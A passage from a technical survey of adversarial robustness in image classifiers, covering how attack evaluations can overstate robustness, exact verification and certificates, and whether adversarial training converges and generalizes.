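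Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, so passing such a test does not establish that a defence is robust. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual defence than for plain adversarial training, which gives an attacker little to adapt to.

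Some test results are warnings in themselves. Besides the two signs of gradient masking already described, a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one and a gradient-free attack that beats gradient attacks, testers can look for others. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes these:

- A larger epsilon should always give the attacker more successes, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed.
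- At a very large epsilon, accuracy should fall at least to the level of random guessing, and a plot of accuracy against epsilon should reach zero. With an L-infinity limit of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, including one that the network gives a different label. Any accuracy left at that point is a failure of the attack.
- An attack designed for the defence should do better than the standard ones.

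A gradient-free attack can also show that a network is less robust than it appeared under PGD. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built one that needs no step size, for networks of piecewise-linear units. Accuracy under this attack was similar to accuracy under PGD for some networks and significantly lower for others.

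Published results sometimes contain these warning signs. In the original evaluation of a defence called Sabre, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among the evaluation's flaws and reports that fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence. The evaluation also compared Sabre with PGD training, whose accuracy it gave as 30% at an epsilon of 0.3, when the correct figure is above 90%.

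The software used to run an attack can also distort the measurement. AttackBench, which tests attacks instead of defences, compared 102 attacks on nine networks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that APGD scored 90.9% on its measure of attack quality when run from one code library and 26% when run from another. Readers therefore learn little from an attack's name unless the paper also gives the code and settings.

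Huang and colleagues found a more subtle warning inside the weak test. Take the gap between the correct label's score and its closest rival's. Let $L$ be the largest fall in this gap that a linear approximation predicts, $D_1$ the fall that one gradient step achieves and $D_{10}$ the fall that ten-step PGD achieves. They define drift as

$$\rho = \frac{D_{10} - D_1}{L}.$$

If the gap starts at 3, the linear prediction is a reduction of 2, one step reduces it by 1.2 and PGD reduces it by 2.4, then the drift is 0.6. The image survives with a remaining gap of 0.6, but PGD gained a lot by leaving the first direction, so further steps may reduce the gap more. The networks' median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their loss of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. If there had been time to test only 11 networks thoroughly, choosing those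 with the highest drift would have identified 11 of the 17, while choosing by accuracy under the weak test would have identified five.

### Curves and the smallest successful perturbation

A stronger attack at one epsilon still leaves open what happens at the others. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against epsilon. Minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, produce the whole curve from one set of results:

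$$\rho(\epsilon) = \text{share of test images whose smallest harmful perturbation is larger than } \epsilon.$$

Suppose the smallest perturbations that make a network misclassify five images have sizes 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, where 0 means the network misclassified the original image. Robust accuracy is then 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against epsilon is the average of the five sizes, 5.6/255. An attack finds perturbations at least as large as the true minimum, so its curve lies on or above the true one.

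An attack built for one epsilon can also produce a curve if it is run at several values of epsilon. *AttackBench* (2024) describes a search of ten such runs per image, which share a limit of 2,000 passes through the network. The benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, draws a curve from these perturbations, and scores each attack by how close its curve comes to that one.

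*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 defences, on 1,000 images each, with sets of minimum-norm attacks that complement each other. At the usual epsilons, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 defences in L2 and 20 in L1, but only 13 in L-infinity. AutoAttack is therefore close to as strong as a much wider choice of gradient attacks in L-infinity, the norm that dominates results on this subject. But the new sets contain no gradient-free attacks, so they are a poor test of a defence that masks its gradients.

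### How two models can swap rank

Most papers have reported accuracy at only one or two values of epsilon. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 used a single epsilon. They then compared small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD attacks at several L-infinity limits. The table gives the networks' accuracy under these attacks.

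| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Bound-based (explained below) | 57% | 43% | 27% |

The adversarially trained network is 5 points ahead at 1/255, 11 points behind at 4/255 and 19 points behind at 8/255. All three epsilons are within the range that papers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a researcher could make either method look better by choosing the epsilon. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of epsilons, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every epsilon in the first set and the other at every epsilon in the second.

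Training can move the decision boundary just past the training epsilon, so that a model counts as robust at that epsilon but has little robustness beyond it. Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this on MNIST, where one network's robustness curve changed slope near its training limit of 0.1. That network's training combined adversarial examples with a penalty for small margins, so plain adversarial training may behave differently. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared an ordinary network with networks adversarially trained at limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and concluded that robustness at one epsilon does not transfer to others. However, the network trained at 0.2 kept substantial accuracy at larger epsilons.

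The ranking of larger networks can also change with epsilon. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one that Maini and colleagues had trained on three norms and an L-infinity-trained one from Wang and colleagues. At the standard L2 limit of 0.5, the three-norm network had 58.9% accuracy and the other had 70.3%. At larger limits the order reversed. Over the whole curve, the three-norm network did slightly better, with an area under the curve of 60.4% of the best possible among the defences tested, compared with 59.5% for the other. When Scionis and colleagues repeated the L2 ranking at ten values of epsilon, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

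Ranking by area avoids choosing an epsilon, but it gives weight to large perturbations, some of which may change what the image shows. It still requires choosing a norm. A network from Gowal and colleagues ranked first of 20 under L-infinity but 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. This fits the third view, that training protects only against the kind of perturbation it uses.

### Exact checks of adversarially trained networks

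Attacks of every kind leave the doubt that a harmful perturbation exists and nobody has found it. For small networks, exact verification can remove that doubt. Most such networks consist of linear steps and units called ReLUs, which compute $y = \max(0, x)$. Tjeng and colleagues describe each ReLU with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If $x$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints are

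$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le u a,\qquad y \le x - l(1-a).$$

When $a$ is 0, the constraints force $y$ to be 0, and when $a$ is 1, they force $y$ to equal $x$. A standard solver can then search for an input within epsilon where a wrong label scores highest, or prove that none exists.

The problem is hard because there are so many combinations. With 50 undecided ReLUs there are $2^{50}$ patterns of zeros and ones, though the solver can usually rule out most of them in groups. The biggest reduction in computation comes from identifying ReLUs that are already decided, and a small epsilon decides many of them. If $x$ stays positive over the whole allowed region, the unit is linear there and needs no extra variable.

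This let Tjeng and colleagues determine the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST networks on the full test set. The first network in the table was trained with PGD at an epsilon of 0.15, and the others with bound-based methods. The last column counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

| Training and test epsilon | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
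|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 88% |
| Bound-based, 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| Bound-based, 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| Bound-based, 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| Bound-based, 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

The first row directly supports the view that adversarial training makes a model robust to perturbations within epsilon. PGD overestimated that network's robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, and 90.26% is proved against every possible attack within the test epsilon. But the network had only 400 ReLUs, and it was tested at a smaller epsilon than it was trained on.

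The lower rows show that PGD becomes less reliable as epsilon grows. Tjeng and colleagues found that it mostly misses images whose smallest harmful perturbation is only just within epsilon. A random start succeeds if the gradient leads from it to a harmful point, and probably few starts do when harmful points exist only near the edge of the region. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore appear robust to PGD if many of its harmful perturbations are just inside epsilon.

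In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured distances instead of accuracy. They took ten MNIST images and, for each of the nine wrong labels, searched for the smallest L-infinity change that would make a network give the image that label. They compared two networks with three layers of 24 units, one trained ordinarily and the other trained adversarially by Mądry's method. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average smallest change was 0.039 after ordinary training and 0.165 after adversarial training, about four times as large. In seven of the 35 cases, the smallest change was lower after adversarial training, by 13% on average.

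Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also looks for small perturbations but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest, came within about 12% of the true minimum on average on both networks. If adversarial training had mainly made the gradients misleading, the attack should have done noticeably worse on the adversarially trained network. The result therefore counts against the second view for PGD training, though only on a tiny network. Some errors were larger than average. For the digit 9, the true minimum on the adversarially trained network was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's result. Random starts did not help much in such cases. A small first step in the right direction did, but choosing that direction required already knowing the answer.

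### What verifiers can handle

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many of its ReLUs remain undecided than on its size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs. For a typical image, the network with bound-based training had about 121 undecided ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the adversarially trained network had about 546 and took 136 seconds. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, verification could only narrow the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy to between 92.79% and 95.79%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and bound-based training, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images.

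Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace the general solver with fast bound calculations that run on GPUs, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. This extends exact checks to larger networks, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. Croce and colleagues wrote that RobustBench relies on attacks partly because exact methods have limited reach.

### How certificates are produced

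The fastest certificates also rely on bounds. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the image has a certificate.

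The ranges contain every possible value but are often far too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from -0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up across layers. Even with tighter methods, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L-infinity distance for small MNIST networks without robust training was less than half the true distance.

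Bound-based training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which makes the network's robustness easier to prove. The network learns to keep its ranges narrow, for example by having more ReLUs whose inputs stay on one side of zero throughout the allowed region. But it also has to avoid functions that are robust but hard to bound.

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the network's inner workings. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

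$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't take much probability away from the leading label. With $\sigma$ at 0.25 and $p$ at 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

This certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many passes through the network for each answer, and not to the original network. Because $p$ is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It also converts poorly to other norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity change of size $s$ can have an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072}\,s$, or about $55s$, so a certified L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 2.7/255.

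### Certified and attack-based accuracy at the same epsilon

The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The upper bound on robust accuracy comes from attacks or from adversarial perturbations that a verifier found, and the lower bound comes from proofs. The second row is the certified network from the discussion of attacks on Mądry's networks.

| Network | Unaltered images | Upper limit | Lower limit |
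|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-based, checked by Tjeng and colleagues | 27.07% | 22.71% | 22.40% |
| Later network trained for certification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.03% | none |
| Top of RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

For the networks trained to be certified, the two limits are less than half a point apart, so weak proofs do not explain their low scores. These networks are less robust than the adversarially trained networks appear to be, and they mislabel more than half of the unaltered images. They would be more robust than Mądry's network only if attacks overstated its robustness by more than 11 points. Years of stronger attacks have lowered its measured robustness by about three points.

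On MNIST, by contrast, training for a proof gave more robustness than training on attacks. At an epsilon of 0.3, the certified network has a proven accuracy of 93.32%, while Mądry's network keeps 88.00% accuracy under attack.

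## Whether the training procedure converges to a robust model

Attacks and proofs measure the robustness of a finished network, but they don't explain why training should produce a robust one. Each update in adversarial training lowers the loss at the current worst perturbation, but it can also make a different perturbation the worst. Training might therefore converge to a robust model, or keep correcting for one perturbation after another without converging.

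Mądry and colleagues justified the updates with Danskin's theorem, a 1966 result about minimizing a maximum, but a corollary they drew from it later turned out to be false.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, the worst-case loss is

$$f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Training has to know how $f$ changes when $\theta$ moves, although the worst $\delta$ moves too. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem, the set $S$ must be compact, which the usual epsilon balls are, and $L$ must be continuous with a continuous gradient in $\theta$. If $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst perturbations at $\theta$, the slope of $f$ in a direction $d$ is then

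$$f'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle d,\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big\rangle.$$

If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss $f$ is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Training can then treat the perturbation as fixed while computing the update, and a small enough step against the gradient lowers $f$.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that when several perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, however small the step. This contradicts Mądry and colleagues, who concluded that a small enough step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero.

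*Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short counterexample. Let $\theta$ be a single number, let $\delta$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the loss be $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ is a worst perturbation. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so training moves $\theta$ below zero and the worst-case loss rises.

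No direction would have lowered the loss in that example, since $\theta$ was already at the minimum. With two parameters, training can raise the worst-case loss even when some direction would lower it. Suppose two perturbations both have a loss of 1, with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Moving the parameters by $-t(2,1)$, against the first gradient, changes the first loss to $1-5t$ and the second to $1+t$, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving them by $-t(0,1)$ would have lowered both losses by $t$.

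Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. If the second loss starts at 0.99, the first perturbation is the only worst one, and its gradient gives a descent direction. But any step with $t$ above 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties seem common, because PGD runs from different starting points end far apart at similar losses. In a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher uses this observation to argue that the worst perturbation is typically not unique.

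Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several adversarial examples for each input. It combines their gradients with weights that add up to 1, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. In the two-parameter example, a third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is $(0, 1)$, the good direction.

On CIFAR-10, this method improved robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, a standard rescaling of values between layers. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher concludes in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

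One possible reason is that the errors cancel over several updates. In the example, the bad step makes the second perturbation the worst, so the next attack should find it. One step against the first gradient and two against the second sum to $-t(0,3)$, which lowers both losses by $3t$. The worst-case loss can therefore fall over a few updates even if it rises in one of them.

### When the attack misses the maximum

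Real networks also don't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, because the loss has kinks and the attacks are inexact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one true maximizer. This requirement matters in its one-dimensional example, where using a point that isn't the maximizer gives a gradient of zero and training stops. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version for approximate maximizers, but only for smooth functions.

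Mądry and colleagues answer the objection about inexact attacks by restricting the perturbation set. If PGD finds the maximum over a smaller set $S'$, they apply the theorem to $S'$ instead of $S$. The update then reduces the loss against an attacker confined to $S'$, but it may not reduce the loss at a worse perturbation elsewhere in $S$, which is how single-step training can reach its degenerate minimum.

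Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem. For an L-infinity attack that ends at $x'$, where the input gradient is $g$, it is

$$c = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x' - x,\, g\rangle.$$

The first term is the most that any allowed perturbation could gain along $g$, and the second is what the current perturbation gains. They found that a low $c$ matters mainly late in training, and that very accurate attacks early in training can reduce the final robustness. However, $c$ is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a network that masks its gradients completely would get a perfect score.

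Even with a good attack, the outer minimization is harder than in ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that the gradients are larger and vary more from batch to batch, which slows the usual optimizer.

### Guarantees for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, avoided Danskin's theorem altogether. They proved that adversarial training succeeds in a certain sense if the network is wide enough. Let $L_A(\theta)$ be the average training loss under the attack $A$ used in training, and let $L_*(\theta)$ be the average under the worst allowed perturbations. For a tolerance $\tau$, their main theorem states that at some step $t$

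$$L_A(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta \in B} L_*(\theta) + \tau,$$

where $B$ is a small region around the random starting parameters. After each update, the procedure returns the parameters to $B$ if they have left it.

The proof uses an argument from online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss function every round and is compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Here the attack determines each round's loss function. Very wide networks are almost linear in their parameters near the starting point, so gradient descent does nearly as well, on average, as any fixed $\theta^*$ in $B$ would have on the same attacked inputs. The attacked inputs are all allowed perturbations, so the loss of $\theta^*$ on them is at most $L_*(\theta^*)$. The average loss of the trained network under its own attack is therefore not much higher than the lowest worst-case loss achievable in $B$.

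The left side of the inequality is $L_A$, not $L_*$, so the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues list this among the limitations. The theorem holds even for an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, where it guarantees only a low ordinary loss. It is therefore compatible with the second view, that the trained model is robust only to its training attack. If the attack always found the true maximum, $L_A$ and $L_*$ would be equal and the theorem would cover every perturbation within epsilon of the training images.

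The required width is also far larger than that of any real network. For $H$ layers, inputs with $d$ numbers, a region of radius $R$ and a tolerance of $\tau$, it grows as the larger of $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$ and $d^2$. Halving the tolerance can multiply the width by 128, and doubling the depth can multiply it by 65,536. With ten layers, $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the first expression is $10^{23}$, ignoring constants.

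A low loss also requires that a robust network exist within $B$. Gao and colleagues prove that one does for two-layer networks, assuming that a related family of simpler functions contains a robust classifier. In general, the width they need for this step grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that polynomial width and running time are enough for ReLU networks, under what they call natural assumptions.

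Robustness requires some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. To fit any labelling of $n$ well-separated points, a family needs a VC dimension of at least about $n$, and about $n \log n$ is enough for some networks. To fit the whole ball around each point, it needs at least on the order of $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 numbers, $nd$ is about 154 million. This supports Mądry and colleagues' claim that robust networks have to be large, although the bound is for arbitrary labels and real labels have more structure.

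### A linear model that never settles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can fail even with a perfect attack and a linear classifier. The paper treats training as a game in which the attacker and the model take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. The attacker chooses the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the model then retrains on the attacked data until its loss is as low as possible.

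Training minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ on large weights. The features are independent given the label, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or beyond.

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, with mean $0.03y$ and an epsilon of 0.06, are non-robust in this sense. If a weak feature starts with a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from the feature on inputs with label $+1$, which moves its mean from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The mean now has the opposite sign to the label, so retraining on the attacked data makes the weight negative. The attacker then adds 0.06 to the original feature, which moves the mean to 0.09, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

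| Round | Weight before the attack | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | -0.03 | negative |
| 2 | negative | 0.09 | positive |
| 3 | positive | -0.03 | negative |
| 4 | negative | 0.09 | positive |

With 10,000 such features, the model can still gain accuracy by using them. After the first attack, a classifier that uses only the reversed sign of their sum labels 99.9% of attacked inputs correctly, but only 0.1% of unaltered inputs. One round later, the classifier uses the sum's normal sign again and is right on 99.9% of unaltered inputs and 0.1% of attacked ones. Neither classifier is robust, and the attacker can always change the attack in response.

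Balcan and colleagues prove that a positive weight on any non-robust feature becomes zero or negative in the next round, and that a negative one becomes zero or positive. This alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero. They therefore also need conditions that keep the model using weak features. The simpler version of their theorem assumes that epsilon is more than twice the mean of each weak feature and that the strong feature matches the label with probability

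$$p \;<\; 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\lVert\mu\rVert_2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\sigma\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of weak means, and $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the features' standard deviations and must be at least 1. The example narrowly fails to satisfy the assumption that epsilon is more than twice the mean. The full theorem replaces this assumption with a similar inequality for every combination of shifts.

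The inequality holds if there are enough weak features and $\lambda$ is large, but it is hard to satisfy. With 10,000 features of mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1, no choice of $\lambda$ raises the right side above about 0.38, so no useful strong feature satisfies it. With a million such features and $\lambda$ near 117, $p$ can be as high as about 0.88. The theorem therefore does not cover many cases in which the weights would clearly keep changing sign, including the one in the table.

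### The equilibrium

The game has a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its move alone. In this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.03, half the allowed amount, which makes the feature's mean zero for both labels. The feature is then useless to the model, so the penalty on large weights makes zero the best weight. At that weight, changing the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. The attacker still shifts the strong feature by the full 0.06, but that feature has a mean of 0.9 and stays informative.

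Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has such an equilibrium, and that the model's weights are the same in every equilibrium and zero on all non-robust features.

Alternating best responses would leave this solution even if they started there. In Balcan and colleagues' version of the procedure, the attacker does not perturb a feature whose weight is zero. The feature's mean then returns to 0.03, and retraining on 10,000 such features would give them positive weights. The equilibrium depends on the attacker choosing a shift of exactly 0.03, although many other shifts would be equally good for the attacker while the weights are zero.

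For a linear model, one can find the solution directly by putting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it too gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. Tsipras and colleagues used the same approach earlier for normally distributed features.

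They compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, and an epsilon of 0.02. Under alternating training, the weights kept fluctuating, and the resulting model had 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training gave 70% for both, as expected from a model that uses only the strong feature. With their $\lambda$ of 0.01, the right side of the theorem's inequality is negative, so the failure also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

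They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST. At an epsilon of 64/255, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, while alternating training reached about 20%. At 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%.

### Full retraining and single steps

Ordinary adversarial training takes one gradient step after each attack instead of retraining the model fully. For a linear model, this difference decides the outcome. When no weight is zero, the gradient at the attacked inputs is exactly the gradient of the objective in optimal adversarial training:

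$$-y\,(x + \delta) = -y x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w), \qquad \text{because } \delta = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w).$$

This is the gradient of the hinge term for an input whose loss is above zero. The two methods are therefore the same when the model takes one step per attack. They differ only when it takes further steps against a perturbation computed for its earlier weights.

The MNIST experiments are consistent with this. With one gradient step per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, which surprised Balcan and colleagues. Using two steps instead of one lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10%, and using three lowered it by almost 20%. The main comparison used five steps.

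A single step can still change the sign of a weak feature's weight, but the change is small. Suppose the learning rate is $\alpha$ and every input has some hinge loss. Ignoring the penalty's small effect, a positive weight falls by $0.03\alpha$ per step on average and a negative one rises by $0.09\alpha$. Each weight drifts to zero and then oscillates within about $0.09\alpha$ of it, so lowering the learning rate during training makes the remaining movement negligible.

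Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found a similar contrast for linear classifiers when a plane can separate the two classes. With gradient steps, adversarial training reaches a large margin in polynomially many steps, while ordinary training can need exponentially many. But if the model moves to an arbitrary minimizer of the loss after each attack, adversarial training can need exponentially many rounds.

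Balcan and colleagues' result is therefore a warning against fitting each batch of adversarial examples too closely, more than evidence that standard PGD training fails. In deep networks a single step is less safe than in linear ones, because the attack may miss the maximum or find only one of several. Balcan and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks for future work. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, by Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, describes the minimizer exactly for linear classifiers when the numbers of inputs and examples are both very large, but it does not describe the path that training takes to it.

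### Randomized classifiers

Some versions of the game have no equilibrium unless the defender can choose a classifier at random. Suppose one perturbation fools classifier A, another fools classifier B, and none fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always wins. If the defender picks A or B with equal probability for each input, the attacker wins only half the time.

According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic attacker and a deterministic classifier. That proof assumes that the attacker leaves an input unchanged if the attack would not change the prediction. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker perturbs such inputs anyway, as in standard adversarial training, so their deterministic equilibrium does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' result.

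*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves convergence for a defender who picks at random from a fixed list of classifiers, where training adjusts only the probabilities. For any given attack, the average loss is linear in these probabilities, so the worst-case loss is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Small steps then bring the average worst-case loss close to the best possible, within a margin that depends on how accurately the attack gives the gradient. The proof does not cover training the classifiers themselves, which is harder.

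### Different objectives for the attacker and the model

In the usual min-max objective, the attacker and the model use the same loss. Ideally this would be the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this replacement works for the model but not for the attacker.

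Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. Training the model to lower this bound limits the error, but an attacker who raises the bound may not raise the error at all. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four labels, of which the first is correct. One perturbation produces the probabilities 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the model misclassifies the input, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another produces 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the model still classifies the input correctly, but the cross-entropy is 1.35. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses the second perturbation, which does not cause an error.

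The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues started from still holds, since a worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 rules out every harmful perturbation. The objection applies when training can't push the loss that low, as in the example. The attack then selects the wrong perturbations for the model to learn from.

Robey and colleagues change the attacker's objective. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases that label's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the most successful of these perturbations. If the search is exact, it finds a perturbation that fools the model whenever one exists. Training still minimizes the model's cross-entropy on the perturbed input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, calls this a non-zero-sum game because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

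They call the method BETA, for best targeted attack. On CIFAR-10 it requires nine searches per image, one for each wrong label. The table compares it with PGD training, using results from Cevher's lecture. The first two columns are for the most robust network saved during each run.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under APGD | Under APGD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
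| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, BETA is no more robust than PGD training at its best, though it is slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Its clearer advantage is keeping almost all its robustness to the end of training, whereas PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. So, at least on CIFAR-10, the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error explains little of the gap between the best PGD-trained network and a fully robust one.

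## Whether robustness carries over from training examples to new ones

Adversarial training can make a model robust on almost all its training images but much less robust on new ones, as it did with Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the same large gap in robustness between training and test images on CIFAR-10, but only a small one on MNIST.

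Near-perfect accuracy on attacked training images is weak evidence of robustness on new images, because a large network can fit almost any labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a network at an epsilon of 8/255. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimizes the loss on unaltered images plus a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. The network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images, though random labels contain nothing that could help it classify new images.

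PGD training did not converge on the random labels. Dong and colleagues traced this to unstable gradients. When they began with the loss on unaltered images and gradually moved to the loss on attacked ones, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

### Robust overfitting

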